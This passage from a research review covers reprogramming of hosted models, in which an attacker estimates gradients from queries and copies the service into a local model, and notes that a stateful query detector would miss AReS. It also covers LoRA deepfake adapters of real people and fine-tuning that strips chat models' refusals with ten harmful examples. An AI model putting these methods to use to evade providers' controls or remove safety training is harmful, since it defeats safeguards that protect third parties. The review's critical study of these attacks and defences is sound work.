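ignoring logarithmic factors and a term for the desired level of confidence. Here p is how many numbers the program contains, c depends on the source network, m measures the variety of label mappings allowed, and ε is the extra error one is willing to accept. Halving ε takes four times as many examples. The formula covers the worst case, and with 148,203 numbers to train and 930 scans it guarantees nothing. That the program nevertheless did better than guessing must be due to something the formula leaves out.

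Ye, Chen and Liu also ran a simulation with 16 possible inputs arranged in eight pairs. For each pair, the learner had to work out which input should get which of two answers, using examples in which 10% of the answers were wrong. Its error was 17.7 points above the minimum with eight examples, half a point above with 64, and at the minimum with 512. The results were identical whether the program or the label mapping determined which input got which answer, as their theory predicts.

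When the source classifier was changed so that both inputs in every pair received the same label, the error was 50% with both 32 and 8,192 examples.

Clarifai's adult-content service has two labels, so if it returned only the higher-scoring one, it could distinguish at most two of the five retinopathy grades. Two labels are enough in principle for autism, but the program has to make the service label the two groups of scans differently. Suppose the service marks as unsafe 80 of 100 scans from people with autism and 50 of 100 scans from people without it. The best mapping treats "unsafe" as autism and the other label as no autism, which gets 80 + 50 = 130 of the 200 scans right, or 65%. Another ten thousand scans would improve this only if they led to a better program.

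The actual service also returns scores, which carry more information than a label alone. Ye, Chen and Liu extend their account of lost information to scores, but not their formula for the number of examples. Tsai and colleagues report that accuracy on autism rises slightly with the number of labels, from 65.7% with two to 67.3% with five and 67.8% with 43. This would be expected if more labels carry more information, but with 104 test scans, such small differences could easily be due to chance.

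### Copying the answers to a local model

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, tried query-based reprogramming on more recent services. The task was to sort satellite images into ten classes, with 16 labelled training images per class and 8,100 test images. They compared the method of Tsai and colleagues with BlackVIP, a later method that also estimates gradients from queries but uses a small network to make a different pattern for each image. Their own method, AReS, trains a local model on the service's responses. The costs in the table include training and testing.

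| Method | GPT-4o | Cost | Clarifai | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 59.4% | $14.60 | – | – |
| Tsai and colleagues | 59.1% | $72.20 | 68.1% | $48.10 |
| BlackVIP | 60.1% | $101.00 | 72.1% | $67.30 |
| AReS | 87.2% | $0.30 | 83.2% | $0.20 |

BlackVIP's gain of 0.7 points on GPT-4o is within the margin of error of about one point. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to GPT-4o's insensitivity to added patterns. In one example, GPT-4o mentioned the alteration to a picture of a flower and still described the flower correctly. The scoring method may also have contributed. GPT-4o does not return a probability for each class by default, so they asked it to write one down, and numbers produced this way may not reflect the tiny changes that gradient estimation relies on.

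AReS begins with a pretrained image network on the user's own computer. The user sends each training image to the service once and records the probabilities it returns. The local network stays frozen, and the user trains one new layer on top of it to reproduce those probabilities, by minimising

−Σ p_service · log p_local,

summed over the service's labels. The user then trains a program for this local model with exact gradients. From then on the local model does all the work. The service's labels need not match the target task, since the aim of the first step is only to make the local model easier to reprogram.

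In a wider comparison on ten sets of images, with the openly available model CLIP standing in for the service, AReS made about 20,000 calls, while the method of Tsai and colleagues made 613 million and BlackVIP made 754 million. AReS also had the highest average accuracy, at 65.4%, compared with 61.4% and 62.9%.

GPT-4o probably contributed much less than the full 27.8 points that AReS gained on it. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the satellite task with CLIP as the service, AReS reached 85.7%. A local model that received no answers from any service reached 80.1%, using the same 160 labelled images to train both a program and a final layer. CLIP's answers therefore added 5.6 points, and the local network and the labels accounted for the rest. Zhang and colleagues do not report this comparison for GPT-4o.

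On other tasks, the copy relied more on the service and matched it less closely. For photographs of 101 kinds of food, reprogramming the local network alone gave 18.0%, AReS gave 68.8%, and CLIP scored 85.9% when used directly. A small local network can evidently learn much from a stronger model's outputs, but it may be unable to represent every distinction the stronger model can make.

GPT-4o is also an old model. OpenAI released it in 2024 and has since released several generations of more capable models. Zhang and colleagues' results do not show whether those newer models are equally insensitive to added patterns. If a model could classify satellite images well when asked directly, there would be little reason to reprogram it.

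AReS changes what a provider can lose. Someone using a reprogrammed service has to send it every new picture, so the provider can charge for each one or close the account. Elsayed and colleagues had in mind the theft of computing time. After AReS, the user owns a working model that the provider can neither charge for nor switch off, and so has taken part of the ability that the provider sells.

Providers can make copying less rewarding by returning less information. In the satellite test with CLIP, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.1% when the service returned only its top label and that label's score, and to 70.7% when it returned the label alone. The local model reached 80.1% without the service, so the first restriction removed the benefit of copying and the second made the results worse than not using the service. However, honest customers also lose scores they may need to decide which answers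 to trust.

### Detecting reprogramming from queries

Estimating a gradient means sending the same picture many times with slightly different frames, which ordinary customers have little reason to do. In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) used this pattern to detect reprogramming. Their detector stores each account's queries and converts every picture into a list of 256 numbers, so that similar pictures tend to get similar lists. It raises an alarm when a new query is too close, on average, to the 50 most similar earlier ones. They set the threshold so that only 0.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs would trigger the alarm.

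The detector clears its memory after each alarm, so it can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries. This reset works as if the provider had blocked the account and the attacker had opened another. In tests with retina and skin images, the detector raised 83% to 97% of the possible alarms. One attempt used 51,480 queries and set off 980 alarms, so the attacker would have needed nearly a thousand accounts.

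An attacker can reduce the number of queries by first preparing the program on a different network whose weights are available. When attempts used this method, the detector raised 68% to 89% of the possible alarms. Even the shortest attempt, with 4,680 queries, set off more than 70 alarms.

Zheng and colleagues did not test the detector against someone who knows about it and tries to avoid it, and they assumed it could store unlimited queries. The ordinary traffic in their tests consisted of varied photographs. A customer with a fixed camera, who sends thousands of nearly identical pictures for legitimate reasons, might set off many more false alarms. The detector is also unlikely to flag AReS, which sends each training picture only once and so produces no series of near-copies.

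Neither Zheng and colleagues nor the developers of these methods report a real case of someone reprogramming a service against its provider's wishes. The captcha-solving attack that Elsayed and colleagues imagined in 2018 was still hypothetical in 2022. The lack of reports is weak evidence that such abuse is rare, because a provider that isn't looking for reprogramming is unlikely to notice it. The poor return is a better reason to think so. Tsai and colleagues spent $23 to get a classifier about as accurate as methods already published for the same scans, and they would have had to pay again for every new scan.

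## Speech and language models reused on time series and proteins

Elsayed, Tsai and their colleagues reprogrammed classifiers that received pictures, or grids of numbers that fit inside a picture. Researchers have also reused models for tasks much further from the original ones. They have classified heartbeats with a network that recognises spoken commands, and used language models to sort proteins and forecast electricity use. Many of these attempts gave good results, but it is harder to tell whether the original training was the reason, since people have also reprogrammed networks with random weights.

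### Heartbeats in a speech-command network

*Voice2Series* (Yang, Tsai and Chen, 2021) reused a network of about 200,000 weights that recognises 35 short spoken words, such as "yes" and "up". The network receives a one-second recording as a list of about 16,000 numbers. A time series, such as heartbeat voltages or sensor readings, is also an ordered list of numbers, but those in this experiment had only 24 to 2,709. Yang and colleagues kept the network frozen, placed between one and ten copies of the series in the recording, and filled the rest with a program of about 16,000 trained numbers. For the label mapping, they randomly assigned each answer an equal share of the 35 words and averaged those words' probabilities.

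Yang and colleagues tested Voice2Series on 30 datasets from a standard archive, each with between 20 and 3,636 training series. They compared its accuracy on each dataset with the best published result by any method. Voice2Series did better on 13 datasets, equally well on six and worse on 11. Its average accuracy was 89.4%, compared with 88.0% for the best published results. That is a good result for a single method against the best of many, although Yang and colleagues also chose among 50 combinations of settings for each dataset.

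The second baseline, fine-tuning the same speech network, averaged 57.6%. It scored 100% on four datasets but 9.5% on another with seven classes, which is worse than guessing. These erratic results suggest that something went wrong in the fine-tuning, so they are weak evidence that reprogramming is the better method.

Neither baseline uses an untrained network, so neither shows whether the speech training helped. In the closest test, which changed the source data, the same kind of network averaged 89.4% after training on spoken words, but 81 to 84% after training on three collections of other sounds. Yang and colleagues suggest that the spoken words did best because their recordings were short, like the time series. If so, the advantage came from the length of the recordings and not from anything particular to speech.

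### A bound on the target error

Yang and colleagues also give an upper bound on the error of a reprogrammed classifier:

target error ≤ source error + 2√K · W.

K is the number of source labels. Both errors measure the average distance between the network's list of probabilities and the correct list, which has a 1 for the right label and a 0 for every other label. A fully confident right answer has an error of 0, and a fully confident wrong one has an error of √2, or about 1.41.

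W is the Wasserstein-1 distance between two sets of points, one from the speech recordings and the other from the time series with the program added. Each point is the list of K raw scores that the network computes for one input, just before it turns them into probabilities. W is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must be moved to turn it into the other.

Chen concludes from the bound that reprogramming should improve with a more accurate source model and with a program that brings the two clouds closer together. Yang and colleagues' comparison of seven source networks gives some support to the second claim. They measured distance with an approximation to W, and the smaller the distance, the higher the average accuracy on the target tasks. The closest network had a distance of 1.83 and an accuracy of 89.4%, and the furthest had 5.31 and 60.3%.

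The bound is much less useful as a guarantee. With 35 labels, 2√K is 11.8. For the best network, which has a distance of 1.83 and a source error of about 0.17, the bound is roughly 21.8, but the error can never exceed 1.41. The distance would have to fall to about 0.1 before the bound dropped below 1.41.

The bound is also false as stated, because it ignores which time series belongs to which class. Suppose a network distinguishes "yes" from "no" almost perfectly, and the heartbeats produce exactly the same distribution of scores as the recordings. W is then zero, so the bound implies that the target error is close to zero too. But if the "yes" half and the "no" half of the distribution each contain as many healthy hearts as diseased ones, and no other program separates them, half the answers are wrong.

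The mistake is in a lemma that bounds the average difference between the outputs for a randomly chosen recording and a randomly chosen time series by 2√K · W. But a random "yes" and a random "no" produce different outputs even if the two clouds are identical. To be correct, the lemma would need a further condition, such as requiring the series of each class to land near the recordings of the matching words.

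### GPT-2 with its attention layers frozen

*Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, 2021) compared trained weights with random ones using GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and processes a sequence in pieces. Its attention layers pass information between the pieces, and its feedforward layers then process each piece separately.

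Lu and colleagues froze the attention and feed-forward layers, which contain nearly all the weights. They trained a new input layer, a new output layer, the weights that encode each piece's position, and the weights that rescale signals inside the network. For small photographs, the trained weights were about 0.086% of the total. The method is not pure input reprogramming, because some of the trained weights lie inside the network. However, information could pass between pieces only through frozen layers.

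The seven tasks included recalling strings of bits, evaluating nested list operations (ListOps), classifying images and assigning proteins to one of 1,195 folds. Lu and colleagues reported that the frozen GPT-2 did about as well as transformers trained entirely on the target task. GPT-2 scored 38.4% on ListOps and 98.0% on handwritten digits, while the fully trained transformers scored 38% and 99.1%. A frozen transformer with random weights scored 34.3% on ListOps and 91.7% on the digits.

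The first of these comparisons depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Lu and colleagues had used the same rate for nearly every task. Rothermel, Li and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (2021). They also fixed the ListOps task, because the original code had cut sequences of up to 2,000 symbols to 512 and dropped the closing brackets, which made the long problems impossible to solve. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best learning rate.

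| Network | ListOps | Digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, one pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Frozen, pretrained on text | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Fully trained from random weights | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Fully trained from text-pretrained weights | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Full training beat freezing on every task, by a wide margin on all but the digits. Among the frozen networks, the one pretrained on text always beat the one with random weights, by 0.5 to 10.5 points, so the weights learned from text were useful for these tasks. When all the weights were trained, the text-pretrained network had a clear advantage only on the hardest image task.

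Some of the benefit of training on text may come only from the scale of the resulting weights. Lu and colleagues tested this by drawing new random weights with the same average and spread in each layer as GPT-2's. These reached 97.2% accuracy on digits, compared with 91.7% for ordinary random weights and 98.0% for the real GPT-2. Englert and Lazić likewise found that properly scaled signals explained much of the difference between trained and untrained image classifiers. But scale alone cannot explain Lu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, where the rescaled random weights reached 56.5%, ordinary random weights 61.7%, and the real GPT-2 68.2%.

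### Proteins and molecules as text

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. Biologists write each kind as a letter, so a protein looks like text in an unknown language. GPT-2 identified the right fold for 12.7% of proteins, compared with 7.5% for a frozen network pretrained on images, though the image network did better on CIFAR-10. Lu and colleagues suggest that the resemblance between proteins and text may explain GPT-2's advantage on proteins. But random weights with the same average and spread as GPT-2's scored 11.0% on proteins, and ordinary random weights scored 9.3%, so about half of GPT-2's gain over ordinary random weights can be explained without reference to language.

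Other researchers have reused BERT, a model that Google trained to fill in missing words. *Reprogramming Pretrained Language Models for Antibody Sequence Infilling* (2022) describes a version that fills in missing amino acids to design the loops with which an antibody binds to its target. One trained matrix converts each amino acid into a mixture of English word pieces, BERT processes the result, and a second trained matrix converts BERT's output back into amino acids.

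*Reprogramming Pretrained Language Models for Protein Sequence Representation Learning* (2023) follows earlier work by Vinod and colleagues on molecules. The trained part is a mapping that builds a representation of each amino acid from BERT's representations of English word pieces. The tasks include predicting whether a protein is toxic, soluble or stable. The baselines are models made for each task and models pretrained on proteins, some of them trained on as little as 40% of the data. Comparing the method with these baselines tests whether it is useful when data are scarce. Testing whether pretraining on English helped would also require a comparison with the same BERT with random weights.

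### Forecasting with the language model removed

Forecasting has become the main test of whether a language model contributes anything outside language. In *Time-LLM*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a frozen Llama, Meta's seven-billion-weight language model. They cut each time series into short patches and expressed each patch as a mixture of "text prototypes", which are learned combinations of Llama's word representations. Before the patches, they put a written description of the dataset, the task and simple statistics such as the trend. A trained final layer turned Llama's output into a forecast. The method trains fewer than 6.6 million weights but, like prompt tuning, requires access to the inside of the model.

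Jin and colleagues reported an average squared error 12% lower than that of a method that partly fine-tunes GPT-2. The improvement over PatchTST, a specialised forecaster with no language model, was 1.4%, and it rose above 8% when only a tenth of the training data was available. Removing the prototypes, removing the written description and using smaller language models each made the forecasts worse. They reported the memory use and speed of a version with no language model, but not its accuracy.

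In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) compared Time-LLM and two methods based on GPT-2, CALF and OneFitsAll, with alternatives that did not use a language model. They made three alternatives to each method. One removed the language model, and the others replaced it with a single attention layer or a single transformer block, neither of them pretrained. They tested each method on 13 datasets with two measures of error, for a total of 26 comparisons per method. At least one alternative beat Time-LLM in all 26, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. Training Time-LLM on weather data took 3,003 minutes, while its alternatives took about two minutes each.

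The score of 26 out of 26 exaggerates the result because each comparison is between Time-LLM and the best of three alternatives. In Tan and colleagues' table, simply removing the language model lowered the error in 16 comparisons, raised it in nine and left it unchanged in one. Their own run of Time-LLM was also often less accurate than the published one. With Jin and colleagues' published errors for the eight datasets they tested, Time-LLM beats the best alternative in nine of 16 comparisons, loses six and ties one. Tan and colleagues' comparison is probably fairer, because they used the original code and settings. Even with the published errors, the seven billion frozen weights made little difference to most of the forecasts.

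The language model did not clearly help when training data were scarce either. With a tenth of the training data, Time-LLM had the lower error in seven of 14 comparisons and the version without Llama in six. Tan and colleagues also shuffled the input values. If Llama contributed a special ability to handle sequences, shuffling should raise the error more with Llama than without it. On hourly data from an electricity transformer, shuffling raised the error by 52% with Llama and by 56% without it.

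Tan and colleagues also gave CALF's GPT-2 random weights and trained all of them on the time series. This version had the lowest error in eight of 16 comparisons, while the original CALF, which uses a pretrained GPT-2 and an adapter, had the lowest error in three. When they froze GPT-2 and used no adapter, pretrained weights beat random ones in 14 of 16 comparisons, though by small margins. Rothermel and colleagues had found a similar pattern with images. Pretrained weights were better than random ones when frozen, but training the weights for the target task removed most of the advantage.

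### Replies to the challenge

A second critical study, *Understanding Why Large Language Models Can Be Ineffective in Time Series Analysis* (2024), reached a similar conclusion for forecasting, classifying, filling gaps and detecting anomalies. It attributes the poor results largely to "pseudo-alignment", meaning that the methods fail to connect the structure of a time series with that of language. A better connection might therefore help.

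Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* that the earlier tests were too narrow. In those tests, researchers mostly trained and tested a separate model on each small dataset, and some used only a few of the language model's layers. Qiu and colleagues trained one model on 55 datasets, using all of GPT-2, and tested it on ten of those datasets and seven new ones. With GPT-2 frozen, the pretrained version had a lower error than the version without a language model on six of the ten datasets used in training and six of the seven new ones.

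The benefit was greatest for series whose statistical behaviour changes over time. On NASDAQ share data, which the model had not trained on, the squared error was 0.735 with the pretrained GPT-2 and 1.854 without it. On electricity consumption, a steadier series that was in the training data, the error was 0.168 with GPT-2 and 0.158 without it.

Pretrained weights also beat random ones on all 17 datasets when GPT-2 was frozen, but this was an easy comparison to win because a frozen random GPT-2 gave a higher average absolute error than no language model on every dataset. The comparison with no language model is more informative, and the pretrained GPT-2 won it on 12 of the 17. Replacing GPT-2 with Qwen3, a much stronger language model, did not consistently improve the forecasts, so being better at language does not reliably make a model better at forecasting.

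In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) try to explain what carries over. They trained a small Qwen3 model to forecast, starting either from its pretrained weights or from random ones. The model with random weights needed 6.8 times as many training steps to reach the same error. Even when they trained only the input and output layers of the pretrained model, a model with all its layers trained from random weights needed 2.3 times as many steps to match it.

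Their explanation is that text, like many time series, contains repetition, trends and long-range dependencies, and that a network trained on text develops internal patterns that suit both. To test this, they ran encyclopedia passages through the frozen model and trained a single linear formula to turn its internal state at each word into a number. The resulting curves had to resemble real time series. The curves from 1,920 passages matched 686 different series, compared with 54 when the model had random weights.

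This fits the explanation, but the formula had 28,672 adjustable numbers and was trained to produce exactly this resemblance. The curves forecast better than repeating the last known value in only 37% of cases, although their average squared error was 16% lower. Roger and colleagues also mainly compare pretrained weights with random ones in the same network, whereas Tan and colleagues had asked whether a much smaller forecaster would do just as well.

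### What follows for risk

Researchers have used GPT-2 to recognise protein folds and a speech-command network to classify heartbeats, though neither model was built for those tasks. Neither the developer's intended uses nor the kind of data in the training set therefore limits what other people can do with a model. Someone assessing a model before release cannot assume that a model made for English is useless for biology.

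But a reuse may succeed because of the added layers, the new training data, or merely weights of a suitable size, rather than the model's pretrained knowledge. Estimating the risk that a release adds therefore requires knowing how well the same person could have done without the model. According to Tan and colleagues' figures, a forecaster who could not get Llama would usually lose little accuracy and would save about 50 hours of training. The loss would often be large, according to Qiu and colleagues' figures, for a forecaster with no past data from the series in question.

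An evaluator can separate these cases by repeating a worrying reuse with suitably scaled random weights, and again with a small model trained from scratch, tuning the learning rate each time. The same controls would help evaluators judge genome models that researchers have retrained on viruses the developers left out. A high score after retraining may come from the model's earlier training on other genomes or from the added virus data. Withholding the model would do much to prevent misuse only in the first case.

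## Image generators adapted to depict real people

An image generator makes a picture from a written description. Many start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the description. Stability AI released the weights of one such generator, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022, and Black Forest Labs released those of another, Flux, in August 2024. Either can produce a convincing photograph of someone who does not exist. A user can make either generator depict a particular person it has not learned to draw by training a LoRA adapter on pictures of that person.

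The image generator is essential to this use, unlike the language model in many forecasting systems. A realistic synthetic picture of an identifiable person is called a deepfake. The most harmful kind is intimate imagery made without the person's consent, which hosting sites and a growing number of laws prohibit.

### Counting the adapters

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted models adapted to depict real people on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. They included every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", after checking that the tag almost always meant realistic pictures of an identifiable person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, 80% of them LoRA adapters, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times. The earliest dated from November 2022, and uploaders added almost 2,400 in December 2024.

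Some of the people depicted were not celebrities in the usual sense. More than a thousand models had a tag referring to Instagram, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

Hawkins and colleagues labelled 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux variants by hand, based on each variant's name and description. They took the variants from Civitai and from Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models, and excluded rarely downloaded ones. They judged that 2,081 were meant to depict a real person, and 96% of those depicted women. Variants meant to depict a real person made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants.

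*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found nearly the same total using a different label in Civitai's data. Of 221,304 adapters, 33,804 (15%) had a "person of interest" flag. Wagner and Cetinic identified 8,243 different people, most often actors, but their method could recognise only people with a public record.

A person can make an adapter in about 15 minutes with 20 pictures and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, according to the model descriptions and online tutorials that Hawkins and colleagues examined. They did not test this themselves, and some of the most popular models used around 200 pictures.

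The download figure does not measure harm. The models averaged about 433 downloads each, but one person may have downloaded hundreds of files. The figure also doesn't show whether anyone used the files or how many pictures they made. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not check how realistic or sexual the results would be. About 15% of the models had a suggestive tag and fewer than 1% had an explicit one, but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide a sexual purpose. The count also omits adapters that people kept to themselves or shared in private groups.

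Child abuse imagery falls largely outside these counts. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make realistic pictures of minors, and concluded that Civitai enforced its ban on them well. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes such material, reported a 26,362% rise between 2024 and 2025 in the realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse it discovered. Many of the videos showed real, recognisable children. A rise this steep implies that the foundation had found very few in 2024, and the figure does not separate videos made with adapters from those made with other tools.

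### Why adapters spread, and what a hosted service can block

Adapters are small enough to share quickly, and anyone who downloads one can use it with the generator to make images from a written description, without photographs or further model training. A few makers can therefore supply many users. On Civitai, all the celebrity models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975 of them.

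Users can also combine adapters. Each adapter adds its own correction to the generator's weights, so a user can load a likeness made by one person and a watercolour style made by another, and get a watercolour portrait. The maker of the likeness cannot control what others combine it with, so an adapter published with only innocent sample pictures may still be used to make abusive images.

The developer of an image generator has no control over how people use the model once they have downloaded it. Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion with a licence and a filter for explicit images. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that the licence was effectively unenforceable and that anyone who had downloaded the model could switch the filter off.

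OpenAI had released DALL-E 2 four months earlier as a hosted service, without releasing the weights. The company filtered explicit images out of the training data, blocked requests for explicit content or named celebrities, screened the generated images and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some explicit content past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make intimate images of particular people on a large scale.

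A hosted service is safer only if its operator chooses to block such requests. In late December 2025, users of Grok, xAI's hosted model, began using its picture-editing feature to make non-consensual intimate images, without needing to train an adapter. At the peak, Grok produced 7,751 sexualised images in one hour. xAI could still change Grok's behaviour for every user at once, whereas Stability AI cannot change the copies of Stable Diffusion that people have already downloaded.

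### Ordinary uses of the same adapters

Most adapters do not depict real people. About half of the models in Wagner and Cetinic's data were tagged "character", and a third were tagged "anime". The 30 most downloaded adapters included some that sharpen detail, turn pictures into manga line drawings or imitate Chinese painting, though others were for explicit images.

*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 requests that Civitai users posted between October 2023 and January 2025, offering about $5 or $6 on average. About 62% asked for adapters. Fictional characters were the main theme of 30%, and others asked for art styles, clothing, scenery, logos, mascots or T-shirt designs. In total, 323 requests, or 7%, asked for depictions of real people. Nearly half of all requests involved adult content, but most of those did not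 ask for a real person.

The training method is the same for a face, a drawing style or a company's new chair, so a developer cannot make a generator that accepts only harmless adapters. But a developer can leave explicit pictures out of the training data, which makes the generator less able to produce explicit images of a person when someone adds a likeness adapter. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2 but appears to have included such pictures again for its successor, SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues counted the variants of each generation on Civitai, and the last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

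| Generator | Variants for adult content | Ratio to other variants | Other variants, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 37,075 | 0.49 | 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 186 | 0.20 | 900 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | 28,000 |

Kamachee and colleagues present this as a success for filtering, but allow that changes in the model's design or in users' tastes may have contributed. The last column suggests that these other factors mattered a lot. Adult variants fell by a factor of about 200 from the first generation to the second, but all other variants also fell, by a factor of about 80. Most of the drop therefore came from people making few variants of any kind for Stable Diffusion 2. Users complained that it was poor at celebrities, artists' styles and explicit content. Filtering may well have reduced the harm, but these figures cannot show how much of that reduction a developer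 could achieve without also losing most of its ordinary users.

### Hosts and payment companies

Until 2025, Civitai's rules restricted the pictures displayed on the site more than the pictures a model could produce. Users could upload a model of a real person as long as the sample pictures were not sexual. In August 2024 the site banned paid requests for depictions of real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found that they continued. A notice reminding users of the rules appeared on 86% of the non-explicit requests for real people but only 58% of the explicit ones.

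Payment companies had more effect. In May 2025 Civitai lost its card processor and stopped taking card payments on the 23rd, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The same month it banned all models designed to depict real people, citing payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. In July a second host, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted models of celebrities, also because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

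The pressure influenced the hosts but not the people who made the models, who earned almost nothing from tips. Hawkins and colleagues put total tips for all 34,439 celebrity models at roughly $1,500, or about four cents per model.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which draws on Wagner and Cetinic's data. Users had begun copying the models before the deletions, and they uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face under names that hid the people depicted. That is at most a tenth of the number deleted, and the disguised names make the models harder for casual users to find, but also harder to moderate. Kamachee and colleagues cite reporting that some remained available for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Wagner and Cetinic point out that a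 ban can't remove copies people have already saved on their own computers.

### Laws and their measured effect

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law on 19 May 2025. It prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them when notified. It does not regulate the adapters used to make such images. Some states have tried to regulate the tools as well. Arkansas passed a law in April 2025 that lets its attorney general sue the developer or provider of an image generator used for deepfakes if the generator lacked reasonable safeguards.

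*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reviewed 63 state laws and found that several criminalise creating such images without making clear who counts as the creator. If an image was made with an adapter, the candidates include the generator's developer, the person who trained the adapter and the person who typed the request. Ding and colleagues also list 11 kinds of technology that contribute to the abuse, including model hosts, search engines, app stores and payment processors. They argue that acting against only one of these tends to leave room for a replacement.

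Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tested whether the American law reduced the sharing of these images. A large site devoted to them closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the bill, so they studied the two events together. For each of three other forums, they built a weighted mixture of unrelated adult categories that matched the deepfake category's trend before the vote. They used this mixture to estimate what would have happened without the two events.

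Activity rose above the estimate on all three forums. Over the next 23 weeks, one had an average of 737 more posts a week than expected, and another had 103 more in its category for AI-generated images. The third, an anonymous board, had 3,294 more in a section where 86% of sampled threads began with a request for a deepfake. Most of those requests seemed to be about private individuals, such as classmates, colleagues and partners, who would not appear in a count of celebrity adapters.

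This is good evidence that the two events did not quickly suppress sharing, but weak evidence that they increased it. On the first forum, the rise began in March, before the House vote. Image generators also improved during 2025, which would raise activity only in the deepfake categories and so look like an effect of the law. Some of the increase may have come from users of the closed site. But that site had received about 49,000 posts in seven years, or about 134 a week, so relocation alone probably does not explain 737 extra posts a week on one forum.

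Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured posts rather than adapters, and their data end in September 2025. Civitai's ban came during the same period and did not prevent the rise. Nobody has measured whether the rise would have been greater without the ban.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards are still useful when some capable generators are freely available, because many of the people who make these images are teenagers with little technical skill, and even a modest obstacle may stop them. They cite research on film and music piracy in which removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. The comparison is imperfect because a would-be pirate can buy the film instead, while someone turned away by an adapter host may find an app that does everything for them.

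The European Union's ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Faisal, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, 2026).

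Providers must build in adequate technical safeguards before offering a system in the EU. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. Neither would stop someone who runs the generator and an adapter on a private computer. Enforcement is uncertain even for apps. On the day the ban took effect, Köver (2026) was still asking in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* who would enforce it and how likely it was to succeed.

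## Chat models that lose their refusals after light fine-tuning

Getting a chat model to answer harmful requests usually takes less training than teaching an image generator a new face with a likeness adapter, because the chat model mostly has the relevant knowledge already. In October 2023, two groups of researchers reported how little further training is needed to remove a model's refusals.

### The first experiments

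In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. OpenAI kept GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights private but let customers fine-tune the model through a paid service. Llama-2-7b-Chat is an open-weight model from Meta with seven billion weights.

The harmfulness test used 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that the two companies' policies prohibited, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 compared each answer with the policy and scored it from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the percentage of answers that scored 5.

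Some runs used 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, none of which appeared in the test. Others used harmless data from Alpaca and Dolly, two common collections of instructions and answers, and from LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions and answers about pictures. The table gives harmfulness rates before and after fine-tuning.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | After |
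|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% | 87.0% | 0.3% | 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | – | – | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.

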